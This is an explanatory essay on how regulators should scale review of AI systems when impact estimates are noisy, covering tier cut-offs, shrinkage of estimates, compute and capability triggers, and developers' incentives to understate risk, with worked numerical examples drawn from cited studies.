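# How Much Review an AI System Should Get When Its Impact Is Hard to Predict

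## What a tiered review scheme is

A tiered review scheme is a method by which a regulator sorts products into groups, called tiers, and examines some tiers more closely than others. All products in a tier get the same level of review. Bank supervisors, food inspectors and environmental agencies work this way, and medical device law sorts devices into classes. The EU AI Act applies the idea to AI, with tiers that range from prohibited uses to uses it leaves almost alone. All these schemes depend on an impact estimate, a prediction made before a product reaches the public of how much harm it could do. The estimate determines the review burden, which is the time, money and delay that a review imposes on the developer and the reviewer. If the estimate is bad, the regulator examines the product too closely or not closely enough.

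Regulators accept that danger because they cannot examine everything closely. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, observe that regulators usually have more to do than their time or resources allow. Regulators have always had to choose which rules to enforce and against whom, and a risk-based scheme makes that choice explicit.

The US government's list of its own AI uses gives a rough idea of what share of AI uses are high-impact. The list grew from 1,757 entries in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies marked 445 of the 3,611, about 12%, as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. Suppose a heavy review takes 100 hours of staff time and a light one takes 2. Heavy review of every entry would take about 361,000 hours, while heavy review of the 445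 and light review of the rest would take about 51,000, a seventh as much. This only helps if agencies marked the right uses. The 12% comes from many separate estimates that agencies made of their own systems' impact, and FedScoop reported substantial variation between agencies in how many high-impact uses they disclose.

### One tool, four steps

In a hypothetical case, a small software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks them so that a recruiter can look at the highest-ranked first. The company built the tool on a language model it rents from a larger firm. The regulator runs a review scheme with three tiers.

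A tiered review starts with an estimate of the system's impact. OECD's *Risk-based regulation* (2021) defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its potential magnitude and severity. For the ranking tool, this depends on how many people will apply through it, how often it will push a suitable person down the list, whether that happens to some groups more than others, and how much missing out on a job harms an applicant. Almost none of these numbers are available before release. The company fills in a questionnaire and gets a score of 55 on a scale from 0 to 100.

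Lawmakers can do part of this work in advance. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act as resting on an abstract risk assessment, in which the legislator and the European Commission set the risk levels and criteria for whole categories of use. Someone must still judge whether a particular product meets the criteria. When developers decide which tier their own systems belong to, the arrangement is called self-classification. Toh and Jain (2026) propose a tier scheme in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They consider self-classification fast but unverified, and thresholds in statute authoritative but slow and coarse. They would prefer to have an independent body certify the tier.

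Next, a rule turns the estimate into a tier. In the invented scheme, a score below 30 means light review, 30 to 60 means a middle tier, and anything above 60 means heavy review, so the ranking tool's score of 55 puts it in the middle tier. Real schemes range from three traffic-light colours to the fifteen categories that Black and Baldwin found at the UK's financial regulator. They warn that a number can hide the uncertainty behind it. The company might be confident in its 55, or it might think the score could be anywhere from 35 to 75, but the rule assigns the middle tier either way.

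Choosing the rule is a matter of policy, as The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019) points out, and the score does not settle it. An example in Black and Baldwin's article, with two imaginary firms, shows how much the choice matters. Millco presents 80 units of risk, which £5,000 of enforcement would reduce to 20. Scatterco presents 90 units, which the same £5,000 would reduce to 70. A regulator that always targets the highest score would spend the money on Scatterco and remove 20 units of risk, when spending it on Millco would remove 60.

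The tier then sets the burden. Most schemes raise it in steps, though a formula could raise it smoothly with the estimate. In the light tier, the ranking company would file a short description and keep selling. In the middle tier, it would also have to test the tool on past applications and write up the results. The heavy tier would add a third-party assessment, done by a body other than the developer, and the company could not sell the tool until the assessment was finished. In the US federal scheme, a system labeled high-impact must be tested, assessed for its effects on people's rights, independently reviewed, and monitored, and anyone it decides against must be offered an appeal.

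In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) count intrusiveness as part of the burden of a review, along with hours and fees. A review is intrusive, for instance, when testers need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt a running service. They also want regulators to weigh the burden against the size of the firm, since a test that a large developer would barely notice could occupy a small company for most of a year.

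Finally, later events may change a system's tier. Suppose that six months after release, a retail chain sets the ranking tool to reject the bottom half of applicants automatically, so no recruiter reads their applications. The tool's impact is now much larger, even though the software hasn't changed. To catch this, the scheme needs a trigger, which is a measured or reported fact that moves a system into a higher tier, such as a report of changed use or a certain number of complaints.

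Mougan and colleagues observe that both the estimate of a model's risk and the confidence in that estimate can change over the model's life. They suggest starting with tests that require few resources and moving to more demanding ones when the results are inconclusive or worrying. In their example from computer security, evaluators first show the model which lines of code contain a flaw. If the model fails even with that hint, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world. If it succeeds, that is only weak evidence of danger, but it is a reason to run a harder test.

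### Three ways for an estimate to fail

Suppose the ranking tool's true impact was 75 from the start. The company's 55 is then a case of under-classification, or placing a system in a lower tier than its true risk warrants, by mistake or on purpose. The remedy depends on which it was, but a regulator cannot tell from the number alone.

The company may have guessed badly. Random errors can fall on either side of the true figure, so another team filling in the same form might have written 90. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 practitioners at one large industrial company use an online questionnaire to classify their own AI systems under the EU AI Act. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. In the observed sessions, people whose systems had broad or unfinished purposes struggled most. Some participants probably overstated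 their systems' risk, because several, when they read the list of prohibited practices, thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for.

Specialists disagree too. For *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to judge the risk level of two real open-source systems. One was a résumé-ranking tool much like the invented one, and all five called it high risk. The other was a medical imaging tool that also predicts body statistics from scans. Three experts called it high risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. Two systems are too few to generalise from, and the researchers had picked the imaging tool because its classification was contestable. Still, the experts who disagreed had no stake in the answer. Clearer questions reduce this sort of error,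 and so do second opinions. If four assessors err independently and to a similar degree, their average is typically off by half as much as any one of them.

Averaging scores doesn't correct a bias that all the assessors share. Suppose everyone who assesses hiring tools looks for discrimination within a single employer, and nobody considers what happens when most employers in a town buy the same tool and it puts the same applicants at the bottom of every list. Ten assessors could all give a score of 55 and all be wrong. Bank supervision before the crisis of 2007–9 had a somewhat similar problem. One lesson Black and Baldwin draw is that supervisors needed to combine their firm-by-firm assessments with an analysis of risks arising across the whole financial system.

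Assessors who share a bias need information from outside their shared assumptions to correct it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, favours a system for reporting adverse events partly because regulators can learn from it about harms that nobody had thought to list. However, regulators get this information after somebody has suffered the harm, and the working group cites evidence from medicine that many people fail to report even when the law requires it.

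Understatement can also be deliberate. The company knows that 75 is more accurate but writes 55, because the heavy tier would delay its sales by a year. Better forms and more training won't help, since the company already knows the right answer. Outside checks can help, and so can penalties that make a false answer more expensive than an honest one.

It is hard to tell from a track record which of these has been going on. The best-known attempt is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which compared estimated with actual costs for 258 transport projects. If the estimates had been honest and their errors random, about as many projects would have come in under their estimates as over. But 86% cost more than forecast, the average overrun was 28%, and the record had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concluded that lying explained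 this best.

Their case against random error is strong, although selection could explain some of the pattern. If projects that look cheap are more likely to go ahead, finished projects will tend to have overrun even when the forecasts were honest. (The same thing happens with tiers, because the light tier collects the systems whose makers happened to guess low.) Their case against optimism is weaker. It relies on the argument that a whole profession would not go on fooling itself for 70 years, and on an earlier researcher's interviews with American planners, who spoke of having to "cook" their forecasts. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) names both optimism and strategic misrepresentation as root causes, and gives strategic misrepresentation more weight where political and organisational pressure is high.

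### Missed cases and needless reviews

Putting a system in the wrong tier does harm in one of two ways. A high-impact system may get only light review, which is a missed case (a false negative), or a low-impact system may get heavy review, which is a needless review (a false positive). Unless the impact estimates improve, a regulator who moves the cut-off to reduce one kind of error will increase the other.

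An invented population of 1,000 systems, 100 of them high-impact, illustrates the trade-off in a scheme with only two tiers, light and heavy. Estimates for the high-impact systems follow a bell curve centered on 70, and estimates for the others follow one centered on 40. Both curves have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Cut-off for heavy review | Missed cases (of 100) | Needless reviews (of 900) |
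|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 60 | 25 | 82 |
| 50 | 9 | 227 |

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 catches 25 more high-impact systems and adds 62 needless reviews, or about two and a half for each one caught. Lowering it again to 50 catches 16 more and adds 145 needless reviews, or about nine for each. The best cut-off depends on how bad it is to miss a high-impact system compared with doing a needless review.

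That ratio can vary widely even within one field. Drug regulators must similarly weigh the risk of approving useless drugs against the risk of rejecting good ones, and their usual standard tolerates a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo weighed the two errors by the burden of each disease. They put the best tolerance at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, they found that even 2.5% was too lenient.

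Better estimates reduce both missed cases and needless reviews. If the scatter in the invented population shrinks from 15 points to 10, a cut-off of 55 leaves only 7 missed cases and 60 needless reviews. Understated scores can increase both, depending on which developers understate them. If every developer understated its scores by 15 points, a regulator who knew this could lower the cut-off by 15 and get the original results. If only the makers of high-impact systems do so, a cut-off of 60 misses 63 of those systems instead of 25, and no other cut-off restores the original trade-off, because the scores of high-impact systems now overlap far more with those of other systems.

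### Three kinds of trigger

So far the regulator has relied on what the company says about the tool's impact. It could instead use a compute threshold, a trigger set by a measured input, most often the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Or it could use a capability threshold, a trigger set by what a model has been shown or judged to be able to do, such as finding security holes in software.

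*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares possible triggers by when each can be known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can't test capabilities until the model exists, and nobody can observe the actual impact until people are using it. Outsiders can rerun a capability test, but they may need to monitor the developer's machines to check a compute figure. A self-reported impact estimate is available early and takes little work, but nobody, including outsiders, can yet measure the impact it predicts. Toh and Jain rank tests for dangerous capabilities as the most accurate and most expensive of three measures, followed by benchmark scores and then compute.

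These triggers also describe different things. Self-reported impact usually describes a use, such as ranking job applicants, while compute and capability describe a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus their architecture, and a system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The ranking company sells a system built on the larger firm's model, which the firm may also rent to people who draft letters or debug code. A reviewer couldn't tell from the model's training compute that a retail chain is using it to reject applicants, or learn from the ranking company's questionnaire whether the model can hack into a bank.

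Harm can start in the model or in the application built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the handling of personal data, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The ban and the disclosures applied to the service, but the data may already have been embedded in the model.

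A regulator can therefore have good reason to use both kinds of trigger, as the EU AI Act does. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for using several measures of scope rather than a single threshold, and suggests that compute may matter more for rules aimed at model developers and the number of users more for rules aimed at deployers.

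When the triggers point to different tiers for the same product, Toh and Jain would apply the highest one, so a very capable model offered as a teaching aid would still get the stricter tier. A low self-reported estimate would then do much less harm. The drawback is more needless reviews, since a false alarm on any one measure is enough to raise the tier.

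## How steeply review should rise when estimates are noisy

Suppose every developer fills in the impact questionnaire honestly, so the only error in the estimates is random. The regulator still has to decide how much more review to give a system whose estimate is ten times as high as another's. A small mathematical model can only illustrate the answer, because its euro figures are invented and it simplifies real harm.

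### Reliability and shrinkage

Most AI systems do little harm and a few do a great deal, so it helps to measure harm in powers of ten. On that scale (the base-10 logarithm, or log10), €100,000 is 5, €1 million is 6 and €10 million is 7. Let the log10 of true harm follow a bell curve across all systems, with mean μ and variance τ². A developer's estimate, s, is the true figure on this scale plus a random error with variance σ². Reliability, the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences, is then

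λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

At λ = 1 the estimates are perfect, and at λ = 0 they are pure noise. Given an estimate s, the best guess at the system's true position is

m = μ + λ(s − μ)

In other words, the regulator should move every estimate part of the way back toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. A very high estimate usually comes from a fairly harmful system and an assessor who also erred upward. If the median system does €100,000 of harm and reliability is 0.5, an estimate of €10 million shrinks to €1 million, and an estimate of €10,000 rises to about €32,000. (If the developer has already allowed for what similar systems usually do, the regulator shouldn't shrink its figure again.)

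Errors in impact estimates can easily be large. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) splits risk into the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the expected severity of that harm. For the tool that ranks job applicants, the second probability rises sharply when the retail chain stops having recruiters read the rejected applications. If an assessor is typically off by a factor of four on each of the three, and the errors are independent, their product will typically be off by a factor of about eleven. This corresponds to a σ of roughly 1, the value used in the example below.

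Reliability also depends on how much the systems really differ. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had their five experts check 15 values that a software tool had proposed for the two systems, and 62 of the 72 answers were "yes". Yet the study's agreement statistic, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was −0.03, or about zero. When almost all the answers are the same, there is little real variation for them to reflect. Similarly, if a regulator asked assessors to rank nearly identical chatbots, the ranking would be mostly noise even if each assessor made only small errors. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) also favours broad categories for low risks, but on the grounds that scoring them precisely uses staff time that is hard to justify.

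### From an estimate to months of review

Let r be the number of months of review. Review leaves a share e^(−kr) of the harm, where a larger k means that each month removes more, and each month costs c. The regulator wants to minimise the remaining harm plus the cost of review:

E[H|s] · e^(−kr) + c·r

Here E[H|s] is the expected harm, the average over everything the system's true harm H might be, given its estimate s. Review should continue until the next day of it would cost more than the harm it removes, which gives

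r = (1/k) · ln(k · E[H|s] / c)

or zero if that is negative.

Average harm can be far above the median because harm is skewed. A system with a best guess of €32,000 might cause a tenth of that harm or ten times as much. The lower figure is about €28,000 below the best guess, while the higher one is about €285,000 above it. If harm follows a bell curve on the log scale, the average is 10^m · e^(v(ln 10)²/2), where v = λσ² is the variance that remains once the regulator has seen the estimate.

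Suppose the median harm across systems is €100,000 and τ = 1. Each month of review costs €20,000 and halves the harm (k = ln 2, about 0.69). With σ = 1, reliability is 0.5, and the expected harm at any given rating is 3.8 times the median harm at that rating. A system rated €10,000 has an expected harm of about €119,000 and should get 2.0 months of review. A system rated €10 million has an expected harm of about €3.8 million and should get 7.0 months. With perfect estimates, the same two systems would get 0 and 8.4 months.

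| Estimated harm | Perfect estimates (λ = 1) | σ = 1 (λ = 0.5) | σ = 2 (λ = 0.2) | Worthless estimates (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 0 months | 2.0 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| €100,000 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| €1 million | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| €10 million | 8.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

Review rises less steeply with estimated impact when the estimates are noisy. A tenfold rise in the estimate adds 3.3 months of review when estimates are perfect and 1.7 months when their reliability is 0.5. At that reliability, the 79% of systems rated below about €1.4 million get more review than they would if the regulator took the estimates at face value, and the rest get less.

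The increase at the bottom matters more than the cut at the top. A regulator who believed the noisy estimates would give the €10,000 system no review, and would lose about €49,000 on average compared with giving it two months. Giving the €10 million system 8.4 months instead of 7.0 wastes only about €10,000. (A flatter schedule also leaves a dishonest developer with less to gain from a low number.)

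England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, once had a risk score that belonged near the right-hand column. The score combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and whistleblower reports, and the commission planned to use it to decide which hospital trusts to inspect. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections by large expert teams. Inspectors found poor care at 39 of the 50 trusts with high-risk scores (78%) and at 43 of the 53 with low-risk scores (81%).

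The score may have failed because it weighted every indicator equally, or because trust-wide figures hid one bad ward. The inspectors' own ratings may also have been unreliable, in which case comparing the score with them is not a fair test of the score. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that if nobody could build a better score, the commission might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn, or to choose trusts at random, even if the gaps between inspections grew. This is much the same as the model's result at zero reliability, where every system gets the same review.

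### The cut-off between two tiers

With only two tiers, the regulator needs a cut-off instead of a number of months. Suppose a full review costs €0.3 million. It averts €5 million of harm if the system is high-impact and nothing if it isn't. If p is the probability that the system is high-impact, full review is worthwhile when p × €5 million is more than €0.3 million, so the cut-off is

p = €0.3 million / €5 million = 6%

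This method assigns numerical weights to missed cases and needless reviews. In the invented population of 1,000 systems, 10% were high-impact, and the ranking tool's score of 55 was halfway between the average scores of the two groups. That score doesn't favor either group, so the tool's probability of being high-impact stays at 10%. This is above the 6% threshold for the heavy tier, which corresponds to a score of about 51.

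A regulator might instead ask for proof that a system is more likely than not to be high-impact. In the same population, only systems scoring above 71 would meet that standard, and the regulator would miss 54 of the 100 high-impact systems. This 50% cut-off would be right only if a full review averted about twice its cost, which here would be €0.6 million instead of €5 million.

"Unclear" cases therefore often belong in the upper tier. It is hard to get a probability below 6% from the five experts' split over the medical imaging tool. The hospital scores were slightly better at finding the worst trusts, those that inspectors rated "Inadequate". Of the 27 trusts in the highest risk band, 6 (22%) received that rating, compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). If an inspection had the same ratio of cost to benefit as the €5 million example, the commission would still have had to inspect both groups,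 because both rates are above 6%.

The 6% cut-off depends on the two figures used to calculate it. If full review averted only €1 million of harm, the cut-off would rise to 30%. A regulator who publishes a cut-off should also publish those figures so that others can dispute them.

### When a first look pays for itself

A regulator can run a quick check before choosing between light and full review. Suppose the check costs €20,000, catches 88% of high-impact systems and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Sending the ranking tool straight to full review has an expected net benefit of €0.2 million, which is €0.5 million of harm averted minus the €0.3 million cost. If the regulator orders a full review only when the check flags the tool, the expected net benefit is about €0.39 million before subtracting the cost of the check. The check is therefore worth about €187,000, more than nine times its price.

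The check has no value if no result would change the decision. For a system with a 50% chance of being high-impact, a clean result lowers the probability to 12%, which is still above the 6% cut-off, so the regulator would do the full review anyway. With these numbers, the check is worth doing when the starting probability is between about 1% and 30%, and it is most valuable at the cut-off.

The 88% comes from *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which tested how well software classified written scenarios under the EU AI Act. The software found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it flagged were high-risk. The 82% would fall in a population where high-impact systems are rare. If one system in ten were high-impact, with the invented 10% rate of false alarms, only about half of the flagged systems would be high-impact. The benchmark measured whether the software picked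 the right legal category, which is easier to check than how much harm a system will do.

A person can also do the first look, and it can be very narrow. In the questionnaire study by Schnitzer and colleagues, nine of the 21 people who reported trouble named the question about whether other EU product law already required a third-party assessment of their system. A specialist could settle that point. Participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, yet only 9% clicked for the expert's contact details, so few people may use a first look if it is optional. For the imaging tool, two of the five experts commented that the documentation alone did not support the rule that decided its risk level, a gap that one question to the developer might have filled.

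On the sliding scale, each additional rating saves much less than the one before. A first rating with σ = 1 saves about €38,000 per system on average, compared with no rating. A second independent rating of the same quality saves about €12,000 more, and a third about €5,000. If each rating costs €10,000, the regulator should stop at two. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes another way to save money, in which the regulator judges severity first and pays for probability estimates only where the possible harm is severe.

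### Heavy tails, tight budgets and shared bias

The model is very sensitive to τ, which measures how widely harm varies. If τ is 2 instead of 1, the median system still does €100,000 of harm, but the average rises from €1.4 million to about €4 billion because a few disasters dominate it. When estimates are worthless, this change raises the recommended review from 5.6 months to 17. A regulator with few past disasters on record would struggle to tell which value of τ is right. The formula gives no answer if the tail is heavy enough to make the average infinite.

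Seventeen months is also unrealistic because, under the model's assumption that review halves the harm every month, only about one part in 140,000 would remain, and no real review works that well. If review can't reduce a possible catastrophe to a tolerable level, extending it won't help, and the regulator has to consider restricting the system's use or refusing its release.

Review of low-impact systems may also work less well than the model assumes. Black and Baldwin cite evidence from environmental regulation that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between inspections make little or no difference to how fast compliance decays. In the example, if a month of review removed less than about 15% of the harm, the system rated €10,000 should get no review, even with noisy estimates.

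A fixed number of reviewers changes the level of the schedule more than its slope. With σ = 1, the formula gives an average of 3.8 months per system. If the staff can manage only 2, the best response is to cut about two months from every system whose review is long enough. The system rated €10,000 then gets almost no review, and the one rated €10 million gets 5.0 months. The last day of review on each system then removes harm at a rate of about €82,000 a month, four times its cost. This is a good argument for hiring more reviewers, though it doesn't help the regulator this year.

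Developers also differ in how quickly review reduces their risks, as the imaginary firms Millco and Scatterco did, and the formula represents this with k. Black and Baldwin argue that regulators should leave this difference out of the risk score. Scoring resistance as extra risk would send regulators' staff to the most expensive cases first, while giving resistant firms a lower score would reward resistance.

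Shared bias does more damage, because it makes the estimates look more reliable than they are. Suppose that half of the error variance in the example comes from an assumption that every assessor shares. Averaging ten assessors raises reliability only from 0.5 to about 0.65, whereas ten fully independent assessors would raise it to 0.91. A regulator who judged the error by how much the ten disagreed would miss the shared part and make the schedule much too steep.

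*Accounting for failure* reports that the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary partly blamed the hospital's "club culture" for abnormally high death rates going unnoticed for so long. The doctors had relied on fellow professionals to judge the quality of care, and adding more colleagues from the same culture would not have helped.

Comparing old estimates with what later happened can reveal a bias of this kind. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators reviewed their supervisors' assessments of firms' internal controls and found that supervisors routinely overrated the controls by about 30%. One regulator then changed the weight it gave those assessments to allow for the bias. Such comparisons work when outcomes arrive within a year or so and are common enough to count, but they are far less useful for rare disasters.

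### Putting numbers on AI Act risk

The model depends on someone being able to express harm in euros and assign it a probability. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* finds no official method for calculating it in the Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines.

Even the probability of harm is ambiguous, because it can be stated per interaction or per year. If one interaction in a million causes harm, the risk per interaction sounds negligible, but a service with 10 million interactions a year will harm about ten people annually. A developer allowed to decide which figure to report can therefore choose its own review tier.

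Severity is even harder to estimate. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad, so judges do sometimes put a monetary value on a rights violation. But the Commission has said that AI's effect on fundamental rights can't be quantified, at least not in money. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* suggests ranking harms by severity instead. A ranking would be enough to decide which systems deserve a closer look, but not to calculate the 6% cut-off, which requires harm and review costs in the same unit.

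The article also questions whether the Act uses expected harm at all. An extreme harm with a tiny probability can have a low expected value, yet the Act bans some practices, such as live facial recognition by police in public places (with exceptions), regardless of how probable the harm is. The article interprets this as putting severity first. A regulator who starts with severity will classify different systems as high-risk than one who starts with probability.

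*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability as a number. A statistical test would then establish an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, without access to its internals. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. On collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the test came within 1% of the right answer.

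Levy and Perl's test covers random disturbances to the input but not deliberate attacks. It also assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve, which they acknowledge isn't always true. Such a test can reduce the error in the estimated probability of failure, which is one of the factors that make up risk in the model. The regulator would still have to estimate how much harm a failure does, and for a hiring tool, most of the uncertainty may be in that estimate.

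### Whether uncertainty calls for lighter review

The calculations so far count only what review costs developers and regulators, but review also delays whatever good the system would do. If each month of delay deprives users of €80,000 in benefits, a month of review costs €100,000 in total, and every system should get 2.3 months less. In the example with σ = 1, the system rated €10 million then gets 4.7 months and the one rated €10,000 gets none. The benefits can be uncertain and skewed too, so a regulator who counts the small chance of a disaster should also count the small chance of a breakthrough. Rothstein's *Exploring national cultures of risk governance* describes a broader version of this case, in which advocates of risk-based governance argue that trying to eliminate risk costs too much, distracts attention from the most serious problems and discourages entrepreneurs.

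When little is known about a system's impact, it may be better to release it and monitor it, because real use produces information that no review before release can match. The model supports this if the harm is reversible. If monitoring would catch problems early enough to prevent 90% of the harm, review before release can be 3.3 months shorter, so the system rated €10 million needs 3.7 months instead of 7.0. It still needs the full 7.0 months if the harm is irreversible, because monitoring then prevents none of it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies classify each use partly by how easily they could reverse an error.

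Defenders of precaution reply that observing a system often reveals less about its risk than it seems to. A thousand trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 10 million uses a year, that still allows up to 30,000 failures. A developer who estimates risk by counting past failures would report a probability of zero. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns that this method gives developers a reason to collect as little data as possible.

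The precautionary alternative is to base the amount of review on a pessimistic estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two tests a developer could apply to a model's uplift, meaning how much it adds to someone's ability to do harm. One requires the average estimate to fall below the threshold, and the stricter one requires the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it. The paper also says regulators can ban certain uses in fields such as healthcare or lending when risk estimates are very uncertain, before the risk reaches a critical level.

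The choice of figure makes a large difference at the bottom of the scale. A system rated €10,000 would get 2.0 months of review based on the average. It would get 4.0 months based on the pessimistic figure of about €460,000, which true harm has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and none based on the equivalent optimistic figure.

The average already accounts for the uncertainty, so a regulator who uses the pessimistic figure adds an extra margin and should have a reason for it. One good reason is that the harm could be irreversible. Another is that a pessimistic rule encourages developers to gather evidence, since better data narrows the range and shortens the review. An optimistic rule shortens the review when evidence is poor, so it looks like the worst of the three even for someone who cares mainly about lost benefits. They would do better to count those benefits as losses from delay, where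 others can check them.

A regulator can also start with light review and commit in advance to making it stricter under set conditions. Where uncertainty is high, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends "if-then" triggers, so that certain capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse automatically lead to independent review, tighter access or suspension. This approach suits reversible harms, provided that someone can notice the incidents.

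### Objections to ranking by risk

Some critics object to the ranking itself, however good the estimates are. Small risks add up, and a scheme that scores each site or product separately can miss the total. Black and Baldwin give the example of thousands of farms that each discharge a little effluent into the same river. The model has the same flaw. If a thousand copies of a tool each do €10,000 of harm, they do €10 million in total, but with perfect estimates no copy gets any review. Reviewing every copy would waste money, but a single review of what they have in common, such as the underlying AI model, could be well worth it.

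Black and Baldwin also separate activities that could never do much harm from those that are low-risk only because someone manages them well. A good manager can leave or grow complacent, and then the risk estimate is out of date even if it was accurate when it was made. The ranking tool was low-risk only as long as recruiters read the applications it put at the bottom.

Regulators distort the ranking too. According to The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, each division of an agency tends to argue that its own work is high-risk because that attracts resources, and officials raise their ratings further because they fear a failure on their watch. Black and Baldwin note that an agency may instead label only as many risks "high" as it has the staff to handle. Where firms in higher categories pay higher fees, the agency has a financial reason to keep them there. These errors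 aren't random, so shrinkage doesn't remove them.

Another objection is political. Baldwin and Black (2016) argue in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* that choosing which risks to count and how to rank them always involves value judgements. Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2013) observe in *Risk and the limits of governance* that risk-based methods set priorities and also justify the limits of what government does. Rothstein writes elsewhere that officials in Britain have used the language of risk to reduce the blame they get when something goes wrong, because harm from an "acceptable risk" doesn't count as a failure. A published 6% cut-off could be used in the same way. It would also give critics a number to attack, unlike a vague promise of proportionate review.

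Some legal systems make it hard to use such a number. Vaccinating a third of France's population would have been enough in the 2009 flu pandemic, but the health minister decided to vaccinate everyone because there were no legal grounds for choosing which third. German constitutional law lets the state interfere with people's freedom only to protect them from danger. Rothstein writes that German courts tolerate very small residual risks and have no way to make finer trade-offs between risk, cost and benefit. On this account, the precautionary principle, which became central to German environmental policy in the 1970s, may have been a response more to legal uncertainty about how much harm amounts to a danger than to scientific uncertainty.

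## How and why developers understate risk

The errors so far have mostly been honest ones, but a developer can also gain by understating on purpose. Let S be the cost of complying with the heavy tier, p the chance that the regulator catches the false figure, and F the fine. An honest developer pays S. A dishonest one pays nothing if it gets away with it, but pays F + S if the regulator catches it, because it must then comply anyway. On average, understating pays when p × (F + S) is less than S, which means

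p < S / (F + S)

Suppose the company that makes the job application tool faces a review costing €300,000 and, if it is caught understating its risk, must pay for the review plus a fine of €1 million. It gains by understating unless the chance of being caught is above 23%. If the regulator catches only one false figure in 20, the fine would have to be at least €5.7 million to remove the gain, and at one in 100 it would have to be €29.7 million. The €300,000 is invented but plausible. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems.

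The formula assumes that the company pays the penalty at once and can afford it. A start-up that pays 30% a year for capital values a bill due in three years at less than half its face value, which raises the break-even chance of detection from 23% to 51%. A company with only €500,000 in assets can't lose €1.3 million, so its break-even chance is 60%. Lawsuits and lost customers lower the break-even chance because they add to the cost of getting caught. Many developers would report honestly even if lying were profitable.

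Understated risk is harder to detect when honest estimates are noisy. Suppose honest assessors typically differ from the true score by 15 points, and the company reports a score of 55 when it knows the true score is 75. About one honest assessor in eleven would have given a score that low, so a regulator who suspects the company would struggle to prove that it lied.

### Steps, slopes and clusters

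How the burden rises with the risk score affects which companies lie and by how much. Suppose that understating a score by d points costs a company €1,000 × d² in expected penalties, because larger lies are easier to catch and bring heavier fines. If the burden jumps by €300,000 for scores above 60, a company saves money by understating its score by up to 17 points to avoid the jump. Every company with a true score between 60 and 77 therefore reports 60, and no company reports a score just above it.

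If the regulator instead spreads the same €300,000 evenly between scores of 40 and 80, each point costs €7,500. A company will keep lowering its score until the next point would add as much in expected penalties as it saves, which happens at just under 4 points. Some reports still bunch at 40, where the charge begins, but most companies in the charged range report a score about 4 points too low. More companies therefore understate their scores than under the single step, but by smaller amounts. If the regulator knows about the 4 points, it can add them back, but this corrects the scores only on average because some companies are more willing to lie than others.

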